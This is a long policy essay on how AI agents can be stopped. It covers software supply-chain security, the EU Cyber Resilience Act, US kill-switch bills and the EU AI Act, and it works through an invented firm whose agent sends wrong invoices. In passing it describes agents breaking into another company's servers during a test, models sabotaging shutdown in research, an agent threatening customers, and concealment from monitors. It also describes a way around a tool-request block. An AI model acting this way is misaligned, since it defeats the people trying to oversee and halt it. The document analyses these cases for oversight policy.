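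Maintainers can also sign a release with a private key. Anyone can then check that the file hasn't changed since someone with that key signed it, though a thief with the key can sign files too. Build provenance records which source code and build process produced the file. SLSA, a framework from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines levels for these records. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps its signing key away from the project's developers, so that even they can't easily forge a record.

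Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the maintainers time to fix it before publishing the details. The maintainers then issue a security advisory that lists the affected versions and explains what users should do. If a release is bad enough, the registry (the public store from which people install packages) can withdraw it.

| Practice | What it shows | What could still go wrong at the firm |
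|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Which packages the scaffold contains | Every package works as designed, and the model misreads the price list |
| Signed release | Nobody has changed the file since someone with the key signed it | The signed file has a stop command that misses the sending routine |
| Build provenance | Which source code and build process produced the file | The source code contains the same faulty stop command |
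| Coordinated disclosure and advisories | Which versions have a known flaw, and how to fix it | Nobody has found the flaw yet, or the firm doesn't read the advisory |
| Registry withdrawal | The registry no longer offers that version | The copy on the rented machine keeps running |

None of these practices shows that an agent will behave well or that anyone can stop it. A genuine, signed and fully listed scaffold could still send all 200 wrong invoices. Someone has to test the stop command to find out whether it works.

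### How long old copies survive

Log4j is a free package that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* reports nearly one million attempted attacks in the first 72 hours. Log4j's volunteer maintainers released safe versions the same month, but early in 2022 almost half of all downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*.

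The problem has shrunk since then but hasn't gone away. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) counted about 300 million Log4j downloads that year, of which about 13%, or 39 million, still contained Log4Shell. The share by country ranged from 8% in France and Brazil to 29% in India, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025*.

These figures don't mean that 39 million machines are vulnerable, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. Sonatype also sells tools for finding vulnerable packages, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Contrast Security, another security company, provides a better guide to what people run. In late 2024 it found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* If a repair to a scaffold's stop command spread equally slowly among 100,000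 users, 12,000 of them would still have the faulty command almost three years later.

Sonatype blames downloads of vulnerable components on developers who choose a version once and never revisit it, and on indirect dependencies that nobody notices. It says a safer version was available for about 95% of these downloads. Stricter duties for Log4j's maintainers would have done little to reduce downloads of its vulnerable versions in 2025, because the maintainers had fixed the flaw years earlier.

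Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, so it could withdraw the vulnerable versions itself. But this would break the build of every program that still uses them, including programs that attackers can't reach. Registries are much quicker to withdraw a release if someone has tampered with it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the added code collected cloud credentials, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets from machines that installed it. Willison (2026) warned in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing one of the versions was enough to trigger the theft.

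People noticed quickly, partly by luck, because a bug in the malicious code made machines crash (Trend Micro, *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, 2026). PyPI quarantined the package about 46 minutes after the first bad version appeared. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads of the two bad versions in that time. The number of victims is unknown, since one organisation's automated systems may account for many downloads. LiteLLM's warning covered anyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 UTC, more than four hours after the quarantine (VPNCentral, *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials*, 2026).

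PyPI needed nobody's permission to act, but its quarantine blocked every version of LiteLLM, so for a time nobody could download the clean ones either. The quarantine also did nothing about copies that people had already installed or credentials that the thieves had already taken. If the invented firm had installed a bad version as its gateway, it would have had to replace the keys for both model providers. If its email, code and payments tokens were on the same machine, it would have had to replace those too, which would have meant dealing with five companies in one morning.

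Provenance checks could have prevented many of these installations. The altered versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's public GitHub repository, so an installer that accepted only verified builds from that repository would have rejected them. However, the thefts may have begun with a security tool, since LiteLLM's team suspected a link to an earlier compromise of Trivy, which scans software for known flaws.

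A simpler protection is to "pin" a package, which means specifying the exact version to install. Hnyk found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had not pinned it in a way that would have kept the bad versions out. But pinning can also leave people with a four-year-old copy of Log4j. A sensible compromise for the firm is to wait a few days before installing routine updates, but to install a fix immediately if an advisory reports that attackers are using the flaw. Even a one-day wait would have avoided both bad versions of LiteLLM, while waiting a week to fix Log4Shell would have been a serious mistake.

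### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU. It puts most of the duties on whoever makes money from the product.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Companies or individuals who develop a product, or have it developed, and supply it commercially under their own name | Assess risks, set secure defaults, keep a bill of materials, check components, fix flaws, issue advisories, report attacks | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for the rest |
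| Open-source stewards | Organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with authorities, report exploited flaws in software they help develop | 11 December 2027 |
| Contributors | People who supply code to a project they don't control | None | Not applicable |

Manufacturers normally have to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must report it to the maintainer, fix it in their own product and share any fix they have written.

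An individual maintainer who controls a project but gives the software away is also outside the Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. Under that guidance, software is on the market if someone charges for it or uses it to make money from other products or services. A donation link or separately sold support doesn't by itself put software on the market. Nous Research sells model access through Hermes Agent, so it may count as a manufacturer even though the scaffold is free. The guidance is not legally binding, so a court could disagree.

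The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before the rest of the Act takes effect. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

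Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026), the Act's fines appear to start only in December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty begins. Small manufacturers can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and stewards can't be fined at all. The first published text left some doubt about the stewards' exemption, but the EU removed that doubt with a correction in July 2025.

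### What the Act leaves out

If the theft happened today, a company that had sold an agent containing one of the altered LiteLLM versions would probably have to report it within 24 hours. It would not have to report 200 wrong invoices caused by a model's mistake, because no attacker exploited a flaw and the product's security did not fail. A stop command that does nothing might not have to be reported either, because it could be dangerous without being a security flaw.

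The Act's essential requirements include secure default settings, security updates and logs of relevant activity, but not a way for the user to halt the product. One requirement is to protect the availability of essential functions even after an incident, which is sensible for a door lock but doesn't help someone trying to stop an agent. A product can meet this requirement and still have a stop control, as long as only an authorised person can use it.

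The Act also covers hosted agents much less than installed ones. According to Orrick, it generally does not cover software that runs remotely, without the user installing anything. A hosted service with 100,000 customers might therefore have few duties under the Act, even though it controls all their agents.

The invented firm isn't a manufacturer either, since it assembled its agent for its own use. If it started selling the same agent to other small firms as a program to install, it would become one and would have to check the open-source scaffold as well as its own code. A company that substantially changes someone else's scaffold and sells the result, such as a fork with the approval prompts removed, also takes on a manufacturer's duties.

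### Testing and documenting the stop

Maintainers could treat the stop command as they treat other safety-critical code. Before each release, an automated test could start an agent with a full queue, a background command, a sub-agent and a scheduled job, issue the stop command, and list whatever is still running. Maintainers could publish that list with the release. OpenClaw and Nous Research already document much of this, but Khan's tests of other frameworks showed that stop controls don't always do what they appear to do.

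If the maintainers later learn that a stop command fails, they should publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and gives another way to halt the agent, such as ending the process through the operating system. The usual vulnerability databases are meant for flaws that attackers can exploit, so some of these failures may not qualify. It would help if the databases accepted them anyway, because many companies automatically check their software bills of materials against them. A warning that appears only in a project's release notes will reach far fewer people.

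Registries can keep new users away from a version with a faulty stop command. PyPI lets maintainers "yank" a release, so that installers skip it unless someone asks for that exact version. Yanking suits an honest mistake better than the quarantine PyPI used for LiteLLM, because it doesn't break existing systems. If a plugin secretly disables the stop command, registries should remove it entirely. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting a package does not by itself make a registry a distributor, so for now these responses depend largely on each registry's own rules.

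The maintainers can't test the queue, accounts and connections that a company adds when it sells or deploys an agent, because they never see them. The invented firm built its own sending routine, so even a perfect test by the maintainers would not show whether the stop command reaches that routine.

The firm can test whether its stop command reaches the queue in under a minute. It queues ten dummy invoices addressed to itself and issues the stop command after the third one arrives. The routine sends one every three seconds, so at most one more should arrive. If all ten arrive, the command doesn't reach the queue. The firm should repeat the test after every upgrade and keep the result with its inventory.

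A bill of materials would list the scaffold's packages. To stop the agent completely, the owner needs an inventory that also lists the payment reminders scheduled with an outside company for 17:00, the keys the agent holds and the second model provider.

### Who bears the cost

Volunteers can reasonably object that companies profit from free code and then expect the people who wrote it to make it safe. The reporting duty may add to this work even though it doesn't apply to volunteers. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) says that a manufacturer that traces an attack to an open-source component may ask the project for information and help. Suppose a volunteer's package has as many dependents as LiteLLM, 5% of them belong to companies with reporting duties, and each company sends one questionnaire that takes 20 minutes to answer. The volunteer would have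 39 hours of questionnaires to answer while trying to fix the flaw.

Many volunteers may be unprepared for the Cyber Resilience Act. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported an OpenSSF warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the Act's deadline or unaware of it. In its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), Sonatype also describes package registries as under sustained strain, partly from redundant downloads, and criticises people who treat the cost as "someone else's problem". Sonatype runs a registry and would benefit if others paid more, but its complaint is plausible because a company that downloads the same package thousands of times a day pays nothing extra for it.

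The Act answers part of the objection. It makes manufacturers responsible for the products they sell and requires them to share fixes, so volunteer maintainers receive some of their work. But it doesn't require manufacturers to pay maintainers or help them with anything except flaws. The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to certify the security of open-source software, and companies that use the software could pay for the certification. If such a programme also covered stop commands, one paid tester could check a scaffold's stop command and publish the result for everyone, and the maintainer wouldn't have to answer a hundred companies separately.

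It is fair to ask anyone who publishes a scaffold to describe accurately what its stop command does, give a contact for reporting problems, protect the account that publishes releases, and issue an advisory if they learn the stop command fails. These tasks take hours rather than weeks. Foundations and companies with paid staff should also have to test the stop command before each release. No maintainer should have to monitor running copies or support a project forever.

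The law should be gentler with unpaid individuals, even on the short list. If they faced fines, some would stop publishing, and people would keep using their old code with nobody to fix it. A registry could instead show whether a scaffold has a documented and tested stop, and let users decide.

If the invented firm's scaffold comes from an unpaid individual and the firm installs it for its own use, the Cyber Resilience Act requires nobody to check that the stop works. The firm should have that duty because it controls the agent and needs only ten dummy invoices to test the stop.

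## Shutdown proposals in the United States

In 2024, California came close to requiring a shutdown control for the largest AI models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required anyone who spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. A model provider would therefore have needed a way to switch off the model on its own servers, but not a copy of an open-weight model that the hypothetical firm had downloaded to the firm's own machine.

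SB 1047 also applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the company had to be able to shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models. The firm's small virtual machine would have used far less computing power than that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts to suggest something more workable. Their report kept the bill's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. The law that followed, *California SB 53* (2025), relies mainly on transparency. It requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report critical safety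 incidents within 15 days, but it does not require them to be able to shut anything down.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917 in the House of Representatives, a company would have duties only if it met all of these tests:

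- It operates a "covered technology", or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is exempt if it operates or offers the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

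Few companies earn $500 million a year from one technology. Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that this should reassure businesses that only deploy AI.

A company can meet all three of the bill's tests without having developed anything, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, describes the companies that meet them as developers. A cloud company that resells Claude would qualify if it earned enough from the resale. Covering resellers is a strength of the bill, because the reseller may be the only company that can find a particular customer's account.

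A developer that only publishes a model's weights would have no duties. According to an article republished by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu believes the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he did not rule out covering them later. A hosting company that earned $500 million by running an expensive open-weight model for its customers would still seem to meet the tests.

The revenue test could also exempt new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, nobody would have had duties over Fable 5 before January 2027, and Anthropic had announced a successor by September. A provider that released a new model every few months might rarely have one old enough to be covered. Counting a company's models together would avoid this problem, but the bill does not settle which reading is right.

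The bill's thresholds could change after it becomes law. Within 90 days, and every year after that, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. DHS would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the models' abilities and how developers make the weights available, among other things.

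### What a covered company would have to be able to do

DHS would require each covered company to keep the technical ability to:

1. stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
2. end users' access to the technology;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident or breaks the law or the terms of service;
4. shut the technology down.

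Large model providers can already do most of this. Suspending a single account matters most for agents, because it lets a provider cut off one malfunctioning agent and leave everyone else's running. Suspending a "use pattern" is harder. A provider might recognise a certain kind of cyberattack in its traffic, but it can't pick out every agent sending wrong invoices, since it doesn't know the right prices.

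DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing the model's output, limiting users' access or computing power, disabling a single capability, and moving work that depends on the technology to a backup. DHS would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It could still require only the four abilities above.

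Disabling one capability could work well for agents. A provider could refuse every request that includes a list of tools but keep answering ordinary questions. The firm's agent would then stop making new invoices, while its staff could still use the model to draft letters. A determined operator could get around the block by describing the tools in plain text and having the scaffold pick the commands out of the model's answer.

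The compulsory rules would be due after 90 days, but DHS would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. A company might therefore have to build its controls three months before the standards were published.

### When the government could order a stop

DHS could issue an order once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

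- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

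The invented firm's invoices would not meet the $100 million damage threshold. If each of the 200 invoices overcharged a customer by $810, for example by billing $900 instead of $90, the total would be $162,000. More than 600 firms would need to have the same fault to reach the threshold, which could happen if a faulty model update affected many firms at once.

The bill sets no minimum damage for loss of control, and its examples are not a complete list. A wrong price is probably a mistake rather than an unintended goal. But if the firm told its agent to collect overdue payments and the agent began threatening customers because threats worked, that would look like pursuing an unintended goal, and the model provider would have to report it to DHS within 15 days of learning about it. If a provider's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and it found one such case in every 100,000, it would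 have 100 incidents a day to report, and DHS would need either a narrower definition or a large staff to keep up.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could include any of the four actions that covered companies must be able to take. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". DHS would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or telemetry, and report to Congress.

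Preserving the weights would let investigators test the same model later. But the duty to preserve telemetry probably starts too late, because it begins only with the order. Suppose a provider keeps prompts for 30 days and learns of an incident on day 20. It could delete the prompts on day 30, report the incident on day 35, and still be on time. The bill would work better if the duty began when the provider learned of the incident. It should also make clear whether "telemetry" includes the content of conversations.

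A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore spend a week under the order before its request was denied by default. It could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

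A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day if the violation involved an emergency order. Twenty million dollars is about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company fixed them within 30 days of discovering them.

### The invented firm under the bill

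| Layer | Would whoever controls it be covered? | What an order could do about the queued invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Yes, if they meet the thresholds | Nothing, though it could end new decisions |
| Gateway | Only a very large company that sells one as a service | Nothing, though it could block every model behind the gateway |
| Scaffold | Not the maintainers or the firm, but perhaps a very large hosted service | Only a hosted service could stop its own queue |
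| Credentials and receiving services | Not in that role | Nothing |
| Host | Not for renting out an ordinary machine | Nothing |

The firm operates a system that incorporates a covered technology, but it doesn't offer the system to anyone else or earn $500 million from it. The maintainers publish the scaffold but don't run the firm's copy. Google would probably be covered as the provider of Gemini, but an order about Gemini would not require Google to hold anyone's email.

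An order to the first model provider wouldn't bind the second, and the gateway would switch to the second provider's model, probably within a minute. Before issuing a second order, DHS would have to find that a covered incident involved the second company's technology too, which might be difficult if its model had only continued from where the first one stopped.

The notice might help the firm more than the shutdown would. If the owner learned that an order had cut off the model, they would know to check the queue and the gateway. The duty to notify should fall on the company that holds the customer's account, which may be a reseller.

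A hosted agent service is the most promising target because it controls the loops and queues as well as access to the model. But many of these services would be too small to be covered. A service with 100,000 customers who each pay $50 a month takes in $60 million a year, and it would need more than 830,000 such customers to reach the $500 million threshold. DHS could lower the threshold for hosted agents. It should also state that "shut down" includes stopping queued actions and scheduled jobs, since a service could otherwise stop the model and lock out its users while invoices continued to go out.

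### The two incidents behind the bill

The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems exposed by the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but as written, it might not have applied to either.

A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), published the day Lieu introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this leaves a gap in the bill's coverage. It adds that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, but one of the models involved was unreleased.

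A government lawyer could argue that the testing ended when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and another company's servers are not one. OpenAI could reply that the words "or other structured testing" have no such limit. The government should not have to win this argument before it can act in an emergency.

Some exclusion is justified because researchers deliberately test whether models will sabotage a shutdown, and some models do. Without an exclusion, each such result could require a report to DHS, which would give companies a reason to test less. Excluding conduct that stays inside the test environment would be enough. The exclusion would end once an agent reached a system whose owner had not agreed to include it in the test. Congress would have to make that change itself, because the bill lets DHS update the definitions of companies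 and technologies but not the definition of an incident.

Even with that change, DHS could not have stopped the July attack early. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out, so DHS would not have known before then which company to order. A report due within 15 days could have arrived as late as 4 August, after OpenAI had shut down the last of the related models.

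Fable 5 raised concern because researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Nobody had died, and there was no public evidence of $100 million in damage or of a model pursuing its own goal. Getting a model to find software flaws is misuse, which the bill covers only through the ability to suspend accounts. An emergency order is possible only after an incident. To let DHS withdraw a dangerous model before anyone uses it to do harm, Congress would have to add that power and decide how much evidence DHS needs.

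### Backup systems and restarting

If the government ordered a model offline, a hospital that uses it to sort urgent messages could sensibly switch to an earlier version and keep working. The invented firm's gateway also moves work to a backup, but when an agent is malfunctioning, that switch can keep it running despite the shutdown.

Whether a backup is safe depends on the fault. An earlier version of the model may read prices correctly if the suspended model is misreading them, but it will make the same mistake if the price list is wrong. It may also repeat a mistake the suspended model has already made, because the scaffold sends it the whole conversation. An order could solve this by allowing backups for customers who merely depend on the model and forbidding them for the accounts involved in the incident until someone has checked those agents. To enforce this across companies, DHS would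 have to notify the other providers, and the bill doesn't provide for that.

The bill also doesn't say how a company can restart its system after an emergency order. The order has no expiry date, and no provision sets out what the company must prove to have it lifted. The company can argue that DHS was wrong to issue the order, but if it accepts the order and repairs the fault, it has no defined process for restoring service. The next company could face the same uncertainty as Anthropic did over Fable 5. The bill could require DHS to state in the order its conditions for lifting it, review the order every seven days and let the company restore access in stages. Restoring access to one group of customers first would show whether the repair works before everyone depends on it again.

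### California's new plan

California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom ordered a study of how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. He announced the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Four outside experts advised on the plan, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

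The state's power would be a last resort for when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a report by the news organisation CalMatters. This resembles the backup duty proposed earlier for email companies. The legislature would still have to decide how long a company can delay before the delay counts as a refusal.

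California would also require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The federal bill requires companies to maintain that ability, but it provides for an audit only after a company confirms it has carried out an order. A demonstration beforehand is much better because it can reveal a fault before a real shutdown is needed, which is also why the firm should try its stop command on ten dummy invoices.

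Somebody has to judge the demonstration, and companies often choose and pay their own evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The panel suggests that state officials could assign the auditors instead, and that the state should license auditors and be able to revoke their licences.

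The plan covers some of what the federal bill omits. Independent testing would apply throughout training, development and deployment, so it could include models that a company never intends to release. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours rather than 15 days. Counting from the day OpenAI identified its agents, the July break-in would have had to be reported by 22 July. California could also limit the use of AI to design more capable AI, though this has little to do with stopping an agent like the one at the invented firm.

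For the firm, the state shutdown power would have much the same limits as the federal one, because it applies to AI companies' models. An "immediate shutdown" may also be broader than necessary if the law doesn't include smaller steps, such as suspending one account. A state order could easily affect people elsewhere, because a company that can't sort its users by location might have to switch the model off worldwide.

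These are recommendations, and lawmakers can start introducing bills to carry them out on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

### Where the federal bills stand

In late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the bill will expire and someone will have to reintroduce it. Its chances should be better in the new House, where Democrats will have a majority and Lieu will be caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. President Trump could still veto it.

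Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act in September. The bill, from Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would have required AI developers to install a way for humans to shut their systems down in an emergency.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, another House bill, covers parts of an agent that H.R. 9917 leaves out. The bill, from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would direct NIST to write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and letting people grant and revoke the agents' access. This could help the invented firm far more than an order to its model provider, because revoking access can stop the invoices. But the standards alone would not require anyone to revoke access.

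The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, mainly concerns transparency. Its duties increase with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks and continuing assessments, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast.

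Shutdown orders are not on that list, so California's emergency power might survive. But the state would probably lose the 48-hour reports and mandatory audits it needs to judge when to use that power and whether a company can carry out an order. A developer could also argue that requiring it to demonstrate a shutdown amounts to an audit. California would then have the authority to stop a model but would depend on federal agencies, the press or the company to learn that something was wrong.

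On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a different approach, which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones "to create a federal floor". No matching bill text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu also favours a floor and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Under a floor, California could keep its faster reporting and its demonstrations.

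There are good reasons to give one national authority the final decision on a nationwide shutdown. If several states could each order a model offline, a provider might receive conflicting orders, and one state's mistake could cut off hospitals in the other 49. These reasons don't apply to reporting and testing requirements, which can differ between states without taking a model offline.

### Who should be able to order a stop

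The sponsors argue that AI increasingly takes actions instead of just answering questions, and that no law requires companies running the most powerful systems to be able to stop those systems. Their press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall, president of a group that backs the bill, compares it to the brakes that let people drive fast, and expects developers with good controls to win more customers. Some customers do seem to want such controls. TechTarget reports that companies are already adding similar provisions to their AI vendor contracts, though a ten-person firm has little power to negotiate one.

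Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the Secretary of Homeland Security but is less clear about when a shutdown would be justified and what it would cover. A "loss of control" could be a catastrophe or a minor deviation by an agent, and shutting a technology down could mean stopping a model, a whole agent or everything the agent has started. Requiring a proportionate response helps, but a company ordered to shut down needs to know exactly what to switch off.

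Congress could remove much of this uncertainty without abandoning the bill. It could set a minimum level of actual or likely harm for every kind of incident and require each order to list the models, accounts and queued work it covers.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein was already calling for a proper process in June. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the withdrawal of Fable 5 "a global kill switch" and examined its legal basis. The government had probably relied on a letter that immediately requires a company to get an export licence, with no period for public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but uncertain, partly because using software remotely has not traditionally counted as an export. In January, the House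 had passed a separate bill to extend export law to remote access.

Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. H.R. 9917 does part of this by listing incidents, setting deadlines and providing a route to court. But the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred and also hears the first appeal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that such decisions rest on an outside assessment and include protection against political favouritism, but the bill requires neither. The bill also would not prevent the Commerce Department from using export law again, so an administration could bypass the new procedure by sending another letter.

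*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) similarly complains that in June the government had no trusted process for evaluating a model's risks and no proportionate remedies. The milder measures in H.R. 9917 are a reasonable answer to the lack of remedies, but they would be better if DHS had to require them and explain in each order why a smaller step would not be enough. The bill does little to improve risk evaluation.

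Other critics think a shutdown would do more harm than the AI. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Bambauer and Nguyen imagine an AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, and argue that a kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A sudden stop could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. The bill allows for this by including backups and the suspension of single accounts, and by making DHS consider critical infrastructure. However, DHS only has to consider it when writing the rules, and the same duty should apply when it issues an order. The imagined password change is a reason to keep the shutdown control on a separate system that the AI can't reach, rather than to have no control.

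Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, warns of sweeping government power and serious harm to competition and security. The revenue threshold protects start-ups until they grow past it. The security concern is stronger, because people use the same models to attack and defend computers. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in, it had an open-weight model to fall back on, but a smaller organisation might not know how to run one. An order that suspended attackers' accounts and left defenders' accounts open would avoid most of the harm to security.

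An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that requiring kill switches would deliberately weaken systems the economy will depend on, and that foreign governments will not want American agents if a US company can switch them off remotely. The first part of the argument is weak for models on a provider's own servers, because the provider can already turn them off and the law would add rules for using that control. It would be a strong objection to a law requiring a remote switch in every customer's scaffold, but H.R. 9917 doesn't require one. Foreign governments have more reason to worry, since they saw in June how quickly a US order could cut off their access. A public procedure might reassure them somewhat, though many would probably still want a second supplier outside the United States.

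Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would rather require monitoring than a shutdown mechanism. Giella quotes him as saying that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Events in July largely support this view. OpenAI's agents did get into other companies' computers, but OpenAI could shut them down once it knew they were its own, and most of the delay came from not knowing whose they were. H.R. 9917 would require companies to report incidents they become aware of, but not to look for them. A company with poor monitoring would therefore report fewer incidents, giving DHS fewer occasions to order a stop.

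## Stop and suspension rules in the European Union, Britain and South Korea

The EU AI Act, which is already law, will require some AI systems to have a stop control from December 2027. It classifies systems mainly by their purpose, and most of its duties apply only to those it treats as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between whoever makes a system and whoever uses it, whereas the American kill-switch bill would put its duties on a few very large companies.

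### How the EU AI Act divides the work

| Article | Who has the duty | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider | Before supplying the system or putting it into use | Design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" |
| 20 | The provider | On having reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its deployers |
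| 25 | Anyone who rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk | From the change onwards | Take on the provider's duties |
| 26 | The deployer | On having reason to think that normal use may seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities |

Article 14's phrase "in a safe state" is valuable because a stop button that ended the hypothetical firm's agent loop but let the queued invoices go out would arguably not satisfy it. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so providers will have to work out what it means for each system, with some help from technical standards.

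Perez complains that laws on interrupting AI rarely settle who may stop a system, when they may stop it, what to do if it resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The criticism is fair if Article 14 is read on its own, but Article 26 partly addresses it by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to carry it out, and to suspend use once they have reason to believe there is a serious risk.

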